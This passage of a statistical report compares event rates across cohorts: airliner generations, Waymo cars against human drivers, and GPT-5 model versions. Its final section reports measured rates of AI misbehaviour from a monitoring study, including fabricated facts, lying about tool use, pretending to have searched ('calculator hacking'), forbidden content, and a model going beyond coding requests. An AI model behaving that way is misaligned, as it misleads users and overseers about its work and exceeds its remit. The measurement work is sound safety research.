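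The MAX drew attention only because of its crashes, so the p-value of 0.0009 needs a correction for the number of types that could have prompted the same alarm. Boeing's table has 32 rows for types still in service, and multiplying by 32 gives 0.03, which is still significant. The MAX had made relatively few flights, but a conclusion was possible because the older rate was low and well known and the second crash followed so soon. Investigators also traced both crashes to the same flight-control software, which is stronger evidence than the count.

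By the end of 2025 the MAX had made about 7.4 million flights without a third fatal crash. Boeing changed the software before the jet returned to service, so the roughly 6.9 million flights since then belong in a separate cohort. Applying the same test to the whole record gives a p-value of 0.13, but this assumes one constant rate, so it doesn't show that the early excess was luck. At the older series' rate, the later flights would have produced about half a crash. Having none is what one would expect if the MAX were now as safe as its predecessor, and is almost no evidence about whether it is safer.

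### Generation, calendar time and age

A lower crash rate in a newer generation need not come from the design. Newer jets have flown with better air traffic control, training and maintenance than older jets had when they were new. They have also not yet reached old age. Three quantities are involved: the aircraft's age, the calendar year in which it flies (the period) and the year in which it was new (the cohort). Any two of them determine the third, because

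age = period − cohort

Suppose the logarithm of the crash rate depends on all three:

log rate = α + A × age + P × period + C × cohort

Adding any number d to both A and C and subtracting it from P changes the right-hand side by d × (age − period + cohort), which is always zero. Infinitely many combinations of the three trends therefore fit the data equally well, and collecting more data can't narrow them down.

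Suppose better air traffic control makes every jet 5% safer each year, whatever its age or design. The crash record would look the same if air traffic control had no effect, but each year's new jets were 5% safer than the last and every jet became 5% safer with each year of its life. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption from outside the data. Someone who is sure that jets don't become safer just by getting older can reject the second explanation. Sudden changes are easier to identify than steady trends, because an event that affects all jets in one year changes the crash rate at every age in that year.

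Comparing generations 3 and 4 in 2025 holds the period constant but mixes the effects of age and cohort. Comparing each generation in its tenth year of service would match their ages but mix the effects of cohort and period. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 jets, and they raised that generation's ten-year rate from 0.12 to 0.14. According to Boeing, the aircraft were 20, 32 and 34 years old. The two oldest were carrying cargo, and the youngest collided with an army helicopter near Washington, an accident with no obvious connection to its cockpit design.

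An aircraft's age can affect whether an accident counts as a hull loss. Airbus points out that an aircraft loses value as it ages, so damage that an airline would once have repaired can later make it a hull loss. A young fleet therefore has fewer hull losses than an old one, even if it has just as many accidents. Boeing reduces this problem by comparing the repair cost with the price of a new aircraft.

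Accidents that a particular technology should prevent give better evidence for an effect of design. Fly-by-wire protection targets loss of control in flight, and generation 4's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower than generation 3's. For aircraft that run off the runway, the reduction is 60%. Better training or air traffic control would not obviously reduce loss of control by so much more than runway accidents. Airbus' *Accident Rates* adds that generation 4 has had no fatal loss-of-control accident in the last decade. The percentages still overstate the effect of design somewhat, because they cover each generation's whole history, and generation 3's includes the 1980s.

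If new jets go mostly to airlines in countries with good safety records and old ones end up elsewhere, the operators account for part of the difference in crash rates between generations. A regression can control for the operator's country, but splitting the data this way leaves even fewer crashes in each group.

### Death risk per passenger, and the crashes of 2025 and 2026

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT set aside aircraft design and measure a passenger's chance of dying per boarding. Their paper *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) counts deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News reports their results in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

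| Period | One passenger death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings |

The risk fell 39-fold, or by about 7% a year. Barnett's paper measures this decline, but he does not claim to know why it happened. MIT News quotes him as welcoming research into the causes.

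Although deaths per boarding are a proportion, applying the Cochran–Armitage test to them would greatly overstate the evidence for a trend, because deaths in the same crash are not independent. Annual totals can therefore jump sharply, as they did from 12 deaths in 2017 to 473 in 2018, and their variance is roughly the sum of the squared death tolls of individual crashes.

In the two safer of the study's three groups of countries, 153 passengers died in 2018–2022, 123 of them on one China Eastern flight. If deaths were independent, the standard error of the total would be √153, or about 12. But a single crash can kill many passengers, and the standard error calculated from crashes is about 124. Without the China Eastern flight, the risk in these countries would have been about one in 400 million instead of one in 80 million. Luck could therefore easily explain the last step in the table,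 which Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* puts at a 42% fall, but it could not explain the 39-fold fall over half a century.

Deaths rose in 2025. newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) gives 394, against 244 the year before, in the figures of IATA, the airlines' trade association. Airlines carried about five billion passengers, so the risk was roughly one in 12.7 million, slightly worse than in 2018–2022. The Air India crash accounts for 241 of the deaths, and without it the risk would have been about one in 33 million. Barnett had already dismissed an earlier cluster, three major crashes in about a month from Christmas 2024, as "simply a coincidence" in comments to The Daily Beast's *Are U.S. Skies Safe?*

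IATA and ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, disagree on whether fatal accidents rose or fell from 2024 to 2025. IATA (2026) counts 7 and then 8, while ICAO counts 10 and then 4. Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025* quotes ICAO's claim that the rate fell by 60%. With roughly equal numbers of flights in the two years, the conditional test gives a p-value of about 0.09 for that fall. The previous year's rise was also inconclusive. Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025) reports no fatal accidents in 2023 and four in 2024, which gives a p-value of 0.0625.

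The year 2026 seems to have been much less deadly for airline passengers up to early October. Fakty's *Авіакатастрофи 2026* (2026), a Ukrainian list, includes 15 deaths on a domestic flight in Colombia and 14 in South Sudan. A crash in the Democratic Republic of Congo in September killed 17, according to Dagens PS's *Världens mest osäkra flygbolag*. Two pilots died when their regional jet hit a fire truck at New York's LaGuardia Airport (Adogla-Bessa, *The 7 Deadliest US Aviation Accidents of 2026 So Far*, 2026).

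These 48 deaths are not a complete count, but if no large crash is missing, the risk for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 together is about one in 20 million, close to what a continued 7% annual decline would produce. One more crash with 250 deaths would have raised the risk to about one in 13 million, and the decline would appear to have stopped.

Such a crash may have nearly happened on 30 September, when a flydubai co-pilot attacked his captain with an axe during a flight to Israel. Passengers overpowered him and the aircraft landed safely, according to *What's known about the FlyDubai attack probe and the red flags* (Lidman, Madhani and Magdy, 2026). If the aircraft had crashed, the deaths would have counted in Barnett's measure but not in the accident rates of Airbus or Boeing, which exclude deliberate attacks.

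## Self-driving cars, and the mileage needed to show an improvement

For self-driving cars, the older cohort is human drivers, whose record is so long that nearly all the sampling error comes from the newer cohort. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safer. They started from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles.

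### Three mileages from one death rate

The first calculation assumes that the cars never kill anyone. It is the rule of three with miles as the trials. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the mileage needed for 95% confidence is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

or 275 million miles for the human rate. The result depends on the perfect record and on the level of confidence. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, 64 million miles are enough, and at 99% it takes 422 million. A single death along the way raises the 95% figure from 275 to 435 million.

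The second calculation allows for deaths and gives the mileage needed to estimate their rate to a chosen precision. With x deaths, the 95% interval extends about 1.96√x to either side of the count, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the estimate. To bring this fraction down to 20%, x must be (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. An estimate within 10% would take four times as many miles.

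The third calculation supposes that the cars really are 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and asks when a test would show it. The formula is

n = λ_new × [(z_α + z_β) / (λ_human − λ_new)]²

Showing a 20% improvement with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power takes 11.3 billion miles, over which one would expect 99 deaths instead of 124. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles, for a test with only 50% power. The size of the assumed improvement affects the mileage far more than the power does, since showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

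The formula relies on a normal approximation, which slightly understates the mileage needed here (the exact power at 11.3 billion miles is about 75%) and is useless for large improvements. For cars that are 80% safer, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is fewer than even a perfect record would need to show an improvement. Exact Poisson probabilities give about 580 million.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first mileage, 400 for the second and 518 for the third. Fleets have since grown, and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, Waymo would cover the first mileage in 16 months but would still need 56 years for the third.

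All three calculations treat the human rate as known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock point out that it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013. If it kept falling at that pace, human drivers would themselves improve by 20% in about nine years.

### Waymo's crashes by severity

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in crashes and the number avoided, which together give the actual and expected crash counts. For serious injuries, for example, a 94.82% reduction and 55 fewer crashes mean that there were 3 crashes where 58 were expected.

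*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, provides an independent check. It compares Waymo's crashes over its first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, with human crashes in police records. It takes Waymo's crashes from federal reports but relies on Waymo for the mileage.

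| Severity | Data | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only, serious enough to report to police | IIHS, 50 million miles | 43 | 118 | 0.37 (0.27–0.49) |
| Any injury | Waymo, 271 million miles | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Any airbag deployed | Waymo, 271 million miles | 80 | 437 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo, 271 million miles | 3 | 58 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |
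| Death | IIHS, 50 million miles | 0 | 1.1 | 0 (0–3.3) |

The intervals for Waymo's figures, and the one for deaths, are exact Poisson limits divided by the expected count, so they don't account for error in the human benchmark. These figures support a lower rate at every severity except death. The result is also fairly stable over time. Teoh and colleagues find 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds, and cite a peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, at 7.1 million miles, that found 55% fewer.

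Lighter collisions have no usable human benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, but many such crashes are trivial. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Teoh and colleagues read 736 reports from all the self-driving companies and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of the crashes to the police.

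Driving 50 million miles without a death is weak evidence of a lower death rate, because drivers with the human rate would have a one in three chance of doing the same. Waymo considers its mileage still too low for a separate test of deaths. But its serious-injury category, which includes deaths, contains three crashes up to June 2026, so at most three were fatal, unless a police report is missing. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. One fatal crash would then give a p-value of 0.018, two would give 0.063 and three would give 0.15, so the result of the test depends on how many of the three crashes were fatal.

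The human rate in that calculation is 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice RAND's figure. It counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes rather than people killed, and excludes motorways. With this benchmark, RAND's requirement falls from 275 million miles to about 136 million.

The improvement also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where 404 were expected, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle collisions, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead at 0.09 times the human rate (interval 0.02 to 0.37). Other vehicles ran into them from behind at 0.60 times the human rate (0.35 to 1.03), a reduction that is not statistically significant.

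### Disputes over the human benchmark

Average human driving includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Critics cited by Infobae say that Waymo's advantage over such traffic mostly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking, and Streetsblog USA (2026) calls average human driving far too low a standard. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Nobody has made the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because there is no record of how many miles they drive.

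A second dispute concerns unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers and raises the benchmark to compensate. Without this correction, the expected number of crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696 and the rate ratio rises from 0.18 to 0.26. That is still a large reduction, but the published interval doesn't account for this source of error.

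Geography affects the human benchmark more than unreported crashes do. Waymo weights human crashes towards the streets where its cars drive most, which are often the busiest. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues, who use the whole urban area, find 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of this fivefold difference. Waymo's own rate there is 0.67, so its ratio to the human rate is 0.10 with the first benchmark and 0.53 with the second. The second ratio is too high, because Waymo's count includes injuries that were never reported to the police. Even so, the choice of benchmark changes the ratio far more than sampling error does.

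Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. Of those, 81% caused no known injury, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone on board. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell just as much as crashes with injuries.

Waymo's crash rate counts its own vehicles, so it is comparable only with the American rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A common mistake is to compare it with the rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo look worse because a collision between two human drivers counts as one crash but involves two vehicles.

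These objections limit how widely the lower injury rate applies, but none of them reverses it. The data cover city streets without snow and exclude motorways, and Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says overall figures can also understate unusual failures.

### New software and old miles

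Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and hardware. Pooled, they show whether Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers so far, but not whether the current version is safer or less safe than the last one.

Waymo defends pooling by arguing that splitting the record reduces statistical power, and notes that most of the miles are recent anyway. About four-fifths of the total date from after 2024. The company uses other methods, including tests before release, to decide whether a new version is safe.

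Splitting a crash record by year makes an improvement hard to establish. Teoh and colleagues' figures imply 16 police-reportable crashes in 9.1 million miles in 2023 and 47 in 39.8 million in 2024. The rate fell by a third, but the conditional test gives a p-value of 0.12. Injury crashes rose from 6 to 8, but their rate fell by about 70%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.032 and a two-sided p-value of 0.065. This result is only suggestive, because it is the stronger of two outcomes tested.

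Partial pooling is a compromise in which each old mile and each old crash counts for a fraction w of a new one. With the gamma distribution from the reactor calculations and a flat prior, the newer rate then has

shape = 1 + w × y_old + y_new, rate parameter = w × t_old + t_new

where y is the number of events and t the exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo had introduced a new generation on 1 April 2026. The previous release of Waymo's data, which ran to the end of March, implies 3 serious-injury crashes in 220.6 million miles, and the next 50.7 million miles added none. The 95% upper limit on the new generation's rate is 0.059 per million miles if the old miles count for nothing, 0.034 if they count half and 0.029 if they count in full. All three are far below the human benchmark of 0.21, so pooling hardly affects that comparison.

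The weight should depend on how much the rate usually changes between generations. Let τ be the standard deviation of that change on a logarithmic scale, so that τ = 0.2 means changes of roughly 20%. An estimate of the log rate from y_old events has a variance of about 1/y_old, and using it for the next generation adds τ². Since an estimate with variance v is worth about 1/v events, the old record is worth 1/(1/y_old + τ²) events, which corresponds to

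w = 1 / (1 + y_old × τ²)

Waymo had 156 injury crashes up to March 2026. With τ = 0.2, these count as about 22 crashes, and no amount of old mileage can count as more than 1/τ² = 25. Old mileage is therefore most useful when there are few events.

τ must be estimated from many past generations or chosen by judgement, and someone who assumes a small τ will be slow to notice a bad release. If the new generation had 5 serious-injury crashes in its first 50.7 million miles, the fully pooled rate would still be 86% below the human benchmark. But the conditional test, applied to 5 new crashes and 3 old ones, would give a p-value of 0.008 for a rise.

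### Checking the record again and again

Waymo updates its comparison every few months. Its reported reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92% at about 170 million miles, according to Waymo's announcement, then 94% at 221 million and 95% at 271 million. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% risk of error if someone checks the data once, at a time chosen in advance. Each further check raises that risk. With large counts and equally spaced checks, a two-sided 5% test gives a false positive at some point 14% of the time with five checks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty, and a false positive is eventually certain if the checks never end.

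Changing which results are reported also makes it more likely that random variation will look like an improvement, even when the change is sensible. For example, Waymo's release notes (2025) show that it added serious-injury results to its data file and replaced a combined result for Phoenix and San Francisco with one for all locations.

None of this casts doubt on the result for serious injuries, because the p-value for 3 crashes against 58 is below 10^(−20). But it matters for deaths and for comparisons between generations, where p-values are near 5%. Waymo says it tests an outcome only once a power calculation suggests that the mileage may be enough. This prevents tests with far too little mileage but doesn't correct for repeated testing.

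### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows continuous checking. His sequential probability ratio test compares two specific rates, here the old rate λ₀ and a lower rate λ₁. After y events in exposure t, one divides the Poisson probability of the data under λ₁ by the probability under λ₀. The factors t^y and y! cancel, which leaves the likelihood ratio

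LR = (λ₁/λ₀)^y × e^((λ₀ − λ₁)t)

If α is the accepted risk of a false claim and β the accepted risk of missing a real fall to λ₁, the rule has three parts:

1. Stop and claim the lower rate when LR reaches (1 − β)/α.
2. Stop and keep the old rate when LR drops to β/(1 − α).
3. Otherwise continue.

For α = 5% and β = 20%, the bounds are 16 and 0.21.

To test the old rate against half that rate, let m = λ₀t be the number of events expected at the old rate. The ratio is then e^(m/2) / 2^y, which grows between events and halves at each one. It reaches 16 when m = 1.386 × (y + 4). The results below use RAND's human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

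| Deaths so far | Claim a halved rate at (million miles) | Keep the old rate if this many deaths occur within (million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 509 | – |
| 1 | 636 | – |
| 2 | 763 | – |
| 3 | 890 | 96 |
| 4 | 1,017 | 223 |
| 5 | 1,145 | 350 |

At 271 million miles, any total from none to four deaths would lie between the bounds, and the test would continue.

Frequent checking does no harm because, if the old rate still holds, the average value of LR stays at 1 however long the test runs. Since LR is also never negative, its probability of reaching 16 is at most 1/16, or 6.25%. Wald's bounds are approximate, and in this example the exact risk of a false claim is 5.3% and the power is 84%.

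The sequential test also needs fewer miles on average. A test at one fixed mileage needs 1.78 billion miles for 80% power, while Wald's test needs an average of 1.23 billion if the rate has halved and 0.74 billion if it has not. But if no failures occur from the start, Wald's test needs 509 million miles to show an improvement, compared with 275 million under the rule of three.

The same method can compare two software generations when the older one's crash rate is uncertain. If both drive the same number of miles over the same period, each crash has a 1/2 chance of involving the newer generation when the rates are equal, and a 1/3 chance when the newer rate is half the older. A crash of the older generation therefore multiplies LR by 4/3, and a crash of the newer one multiplies it by 2/3. Even if every crash involves the older generation, LR takes ten crashes to reach 16, while the conditional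 test, applied once, needs five.

Wald's test requires a specific alternative rate, λ₁, and it doesn't estimate the true rate. A more modern method is the confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. One way to construct it is to average the likelihood ratio over many possible rates instead of using a single λ₁. The interval at any moment contains every rate against which this average is still below 20. The user can check the data at any time, and stop or continue for any reason.

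With large counts, a confidence sequence is at best about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary interval, and it gets that close only near the sample size for which the analyst tuned it. Even there, matching the ordinary interval's width takes 2.4 times as many events. A confidence sequence that averages over rate ratios with an exponential distribution of mean 1 widens the interval for Waymo's injury crashes from 0.15–0.21 to 0.13–0.23, and the interval for serious injuries from 0.01–0.15 to 0.003–0.22. That is still a reduction of at least 78% in serious injuries if the human benchmark is right.

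## Misbehaviour rates in four successive GPT-5 models

When a language model gives dangerous advice or claims to have done work it hasn't, the failure goes unrecorded until someone reads the conversation. OpenAI therefore uses one language model to read samples of other models' conversations and count the failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The rates cover only the "Thinking" versions, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

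### How OpenAI samples and grades conversations

Here an event is a reply that the grader flags, and exposure is the number of replies ("assistant turns" in the paper) graded. The paper lists about 200,000 conversations each for GPT-5 (August to November 2025), GPT-5.1 (November and December 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025 and January 2026), and about 700,000 for GPT-5.4 (two weeks in March 2026). GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

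The rates cover part of the models' use, because the samples come only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The samples also exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from software developers and from OpenAI's coding product, Codex.

The paper gives rates under all four models for nine categories of forbidden content.

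| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
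| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Only three of the nine rates are lower for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5, so the table shows no general decline. Among later models, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's request in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 does, though still rarely.

### Forecasts from old conversations

Williams and colleagues wanted to know a new model's rates before its release. Their method, deployment simulation, has four steps.

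1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Grade the new replies in the same way as real ones. The share flagged in each category is the forecast.
4. After the release, grade a sample of real conversations with the new model and compare.

The usual alternative to the simulation is a set of "challenging prompts", real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods can predict whether a rate will rise or fall from one model to the next. Of the 27 changes in the nine categories above, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 20, and the challenging prompts 16. Of the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted 12 (92%), and the challenging prompts 7 (54%).

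The simulation's lead of 92% to 54% over the challenging prompts comes from five cases in which it was right and they were wrong. The reverse never happened, and such a split would occur by chance one time in 32. Three of the five cases are changes in extremism. The challenging prompts drew no unsafe replies there from any model, so they predicted no change, which the paper counts as wrong. The advantage is probably real, but 13 cases are too few to estimate its size.

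Predicting the actual rate is harder. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, the researchers registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a very simple one, that every rate stays where it was under GPT-5.2. For K flagged replies out of N, the score for a forecast rate p is

NLL = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

which is low when the forecast makes the observed count unsurprising. The researchers divided the score by N, took the difference between the two forecasts' scores in each category, and averaged it over the 20 categories. If neither forecast is better, each difference is equally likely to favour either one. The test therefore reverses the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination, about a million in all, and counts how often the average favours the simulation at least as much as the real one does. The p-value was 0.66, so the simulation did not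 beat the forecast of no change.

The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but a few common misbehaviours dominate the average. For fabricated facts (claims the model presents as true although its chain of thought indicates otherwise), the simulation forecast 127 per 100,000 and the no-change forecast was 268, while the real rate was 322. For lying about tools, the simulation was far better, forecasting 198 against a real rate of 207, while the no-change forecast was 65. The result was also sensitive to a single number. The registered file gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. With that error, the p-value was 0.20.

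Simulation is more useful for large changes. It was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But a small simulated decline is weak evidence of a real one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times in either direction, so a true rate of 10 would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.

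Before GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated from simulated conversations that its harassment rate would be 0.056%, or 56 per 100,000. This is 12% below the 63.4 measured for GPT-5.4, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 had been only 36.5. A 12% difference between a simulated rate and a measured one is therefore no evidence of a decline. Simulating more conversations would reduce the sampling error but not this forecasting error.

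### Self-harm and violent wrongdoing

Applying the conditional test to the measured rates requires counts, but the paper publishes only rates and approximate sample sizes. The counts and p-values below are therefore this report's own calculations. Each count is the published rate multiplied by the sample size and rounded, which assumes one graded reply per sampled conversation.

The self-harm rate fell at every step, from 5.6 to 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7. For GPT-5, 5.6 per 100,000 in 200,000 replies is about 11 events. For GPT-5.4, 3.7 per 100,000 in 700,000 replies is about 26. If the rate had not changed, each of these 37 events would have had a 7/9 chance of belonging to GPT-5.4, which would then have had about 29. The one-sided p-value for 26 or fewer is 0.18. The interval for the rate ratio runs from about 0.3 to 1.5, so the data are compatible with a large fall or a substantial rise. (A trend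 test on all four models gives 0.09.)

A series of falling rates is therefore weak evidence of a real decline when each rate is based on so few events. By the square-root formula, detecting a fall from 5.6 to 3.7 with 80% power would require about 88 events from the older model, which means grading 1.6 million replies from each model.

Violent wrongdoing is more common, and its rate fell by 55%, from 35.2 to 15.9. The counts are about 70 for GPT-5 and 111 for GPT-5.4, compared with the 40 and 141 expected if the rate had not changed. The p-value is about 4 × 10^(−7), so Poisson noise can't explain the overall fall. However, the rate rose from 19.7 under GPT-5.1 to 24.9 under GPT-5.2, or from about 39 events to 50. A rise at least that large would occur 14% of the time if the true rate had not changed (29% in a two-sided test), so it may be noise.

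### Sample sizes that don't fit the rates

These p-values depend on sample sizes that can't all be right. One event in 200,000 replies is a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, so a sample of that size can't produce GPT-5's extremism rate of 0.1. The paper reports a 17.9-fold increase from that rate to GPT-5.1's 2.0, which implies a GPT-5 rate of about 0.11, or one event in roughly 900,000 replies.

GPT-5.2's sample also seems to have been larger than stated. For some comparisons the researchers add half an event to each count, so that no rate is exactly zero. In 200,000 replies this would raise every rate by 0.25 per 100,000, but GPT-5.2's rate for graphic violence is 11.4 both with and without the addition. The rate can stay the same to one decimal place only if the sample had more than 500,000 replies. A chart in the June version of the paper by Williams and colleagues gives 300,000 for another measurement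 of the same model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes the production samples as "at least on the order of 200,000" conversations per model, so some could have been larger.

If GPT-5's self-harm rate comes from 900,000 replies, it represents about 50 events instead of 11. The p-value for the fall to GPT-5.4 then drops from 0.18 to 0.058, which is almost significant, even though the published rates are the same. Similarly, if GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each had 500,000 graded replies, the one-sided p-value for the rise in violent wrongdoing under GPT-5.2 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.14. Only the conclusion that violent wrongdoing fell overall would hold, since a larger GPT-5 sample would make that fall even more significant.

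OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the number of flagged replies and the number of graded replies for each category and model. A rate rounded to one decimal place doesn't show how many flagged replies it is based on. Weekly counts would be better still, because readers could use them to check whether the Poisson model fits.

### Counts that vary more than the Poisson model allows

The conditional test assumes that a model's true rate is constant while the model is in use. Williams and colleagues checked this by tracking the weekly rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For the median category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did between successive models. The difference between models was larger than the variation within a model only for the quarter of categories with the largest variation.

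This suggests overdispersion, though it doesn't prove it, because weekly samples are small. If GPT-5's 200,000 conversations were spread evenly over its 14 weeks, self-harm would average less than one event a week, and its weekly rate would jump about even if nothing had changed. The question is how much the weekly counts vary beyond what the Poisson model predicts. The simplest measure is a factor φ (phi), defined by

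variance = φ × mean

The Poisson model has φ = 1. To estimate φ from weekly counts y_i whose expected values are μ_i, one calculates

φ = [Σ (y_i − μ_i)² / μ_i] / (number of weeks − 1)

Suppose a category had 10, 22, 9 and 19 flagged replies in four weeks with equal numbers of conversations. The mean is 15, the squared deviations add up to 126, and φ is (126/15)/3 = 2.8. The standard error grows with the square root of the variance, so an interval must be √φ ≈ 1.7 times as wide. Four weeks are too few to estimate φ reliably. Even with a constant rate, a value this high would occur about 4% of the time.

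For violent wrongdoing, the Poisson interval for the rate ratio between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 is about 0.34 to 0.61. With φ = 4, the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.82, which still excludes 1. The fall would stop being significant in a one-sided test only if φ reached about 10.

Overdispersion can have two causes. One is clumping, as when many passengers die in the same crash. A single user who keeps asking for violent material could produce a dozen flagged replies. But a random sample breaks up such clumps, because a sample of one reply in a thousand will rarely include two from the same person. The other cause is a change that affects all users at once, such as new instructions to the model. Random sampling does not remove this effect.

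The negative binomial model describes the second cause. It assumes that the true rate itself varies from one period to another according to a gamma distribution, the same distribution that served as a prior for reactor accidents. The count then varies for two reasons, Poisson noise and changes in the rate, and the two variances add up:

variance = μ + μ²/k

A small k means the rate varies widely, and the model approaches the Poisson as k grows. Dividing the variance by μ now gives φ = 1 + μ/k, which increases with the expected count. With k = 10, which corresponds to a rate that typically varies by about 32%, φ is 2.1 for a category with 11 events and 51 for one with 500. Overdispersion therefore reduces confidence most in the results with the most events, which look the most secure under the Poisson model.

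Dividing the variance by μ² instead gives 1/μ + 1/k. More conversations reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged. Let τ be the typical variation in the logarithm of the rate from one sampling period to another, for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. The variance of the logarithm of the rate ratio is then roughly

1/y_old + 1/y_new + 2τ²

For violent wrongdoing, with 70 and 111 events, the fall is no longer significant if τ is above about 0.32. With unlimited conversations from the same two periods, that threshold would rise only to 0.34. Whether the fall shows that GPT-5.4 is less willing to help with violence therefore depends much more on how far rates drift by themselves than on how many conversations are graded. Sampling more periods would help, because each period gives a new sample of whatever causes the drift.

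Published rates alone don't determine τ. In the table of nine categories, the median change between successive models is a factor of about 1.5. If ordinary drift over a whole sampling period were nearly that large, the 55% fall would not be convincing. But drift over a whole period should be smaller than week-to-week drift, because short-lived changes partly cancel out.

### Changes in users and instructions

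Wider intervals account for drift that goes up and down at random, but they don't correct for a lasting difference between the periods in which two models were in use. The GPT-5 sample runs from the day of the model's release in August until November, whereas the GPT-5.4 sample covers two weeks in March, starting a week after release. If people use ChatGPT differently in summer, or test the limits of a new model in its first days, the two models received different requests.

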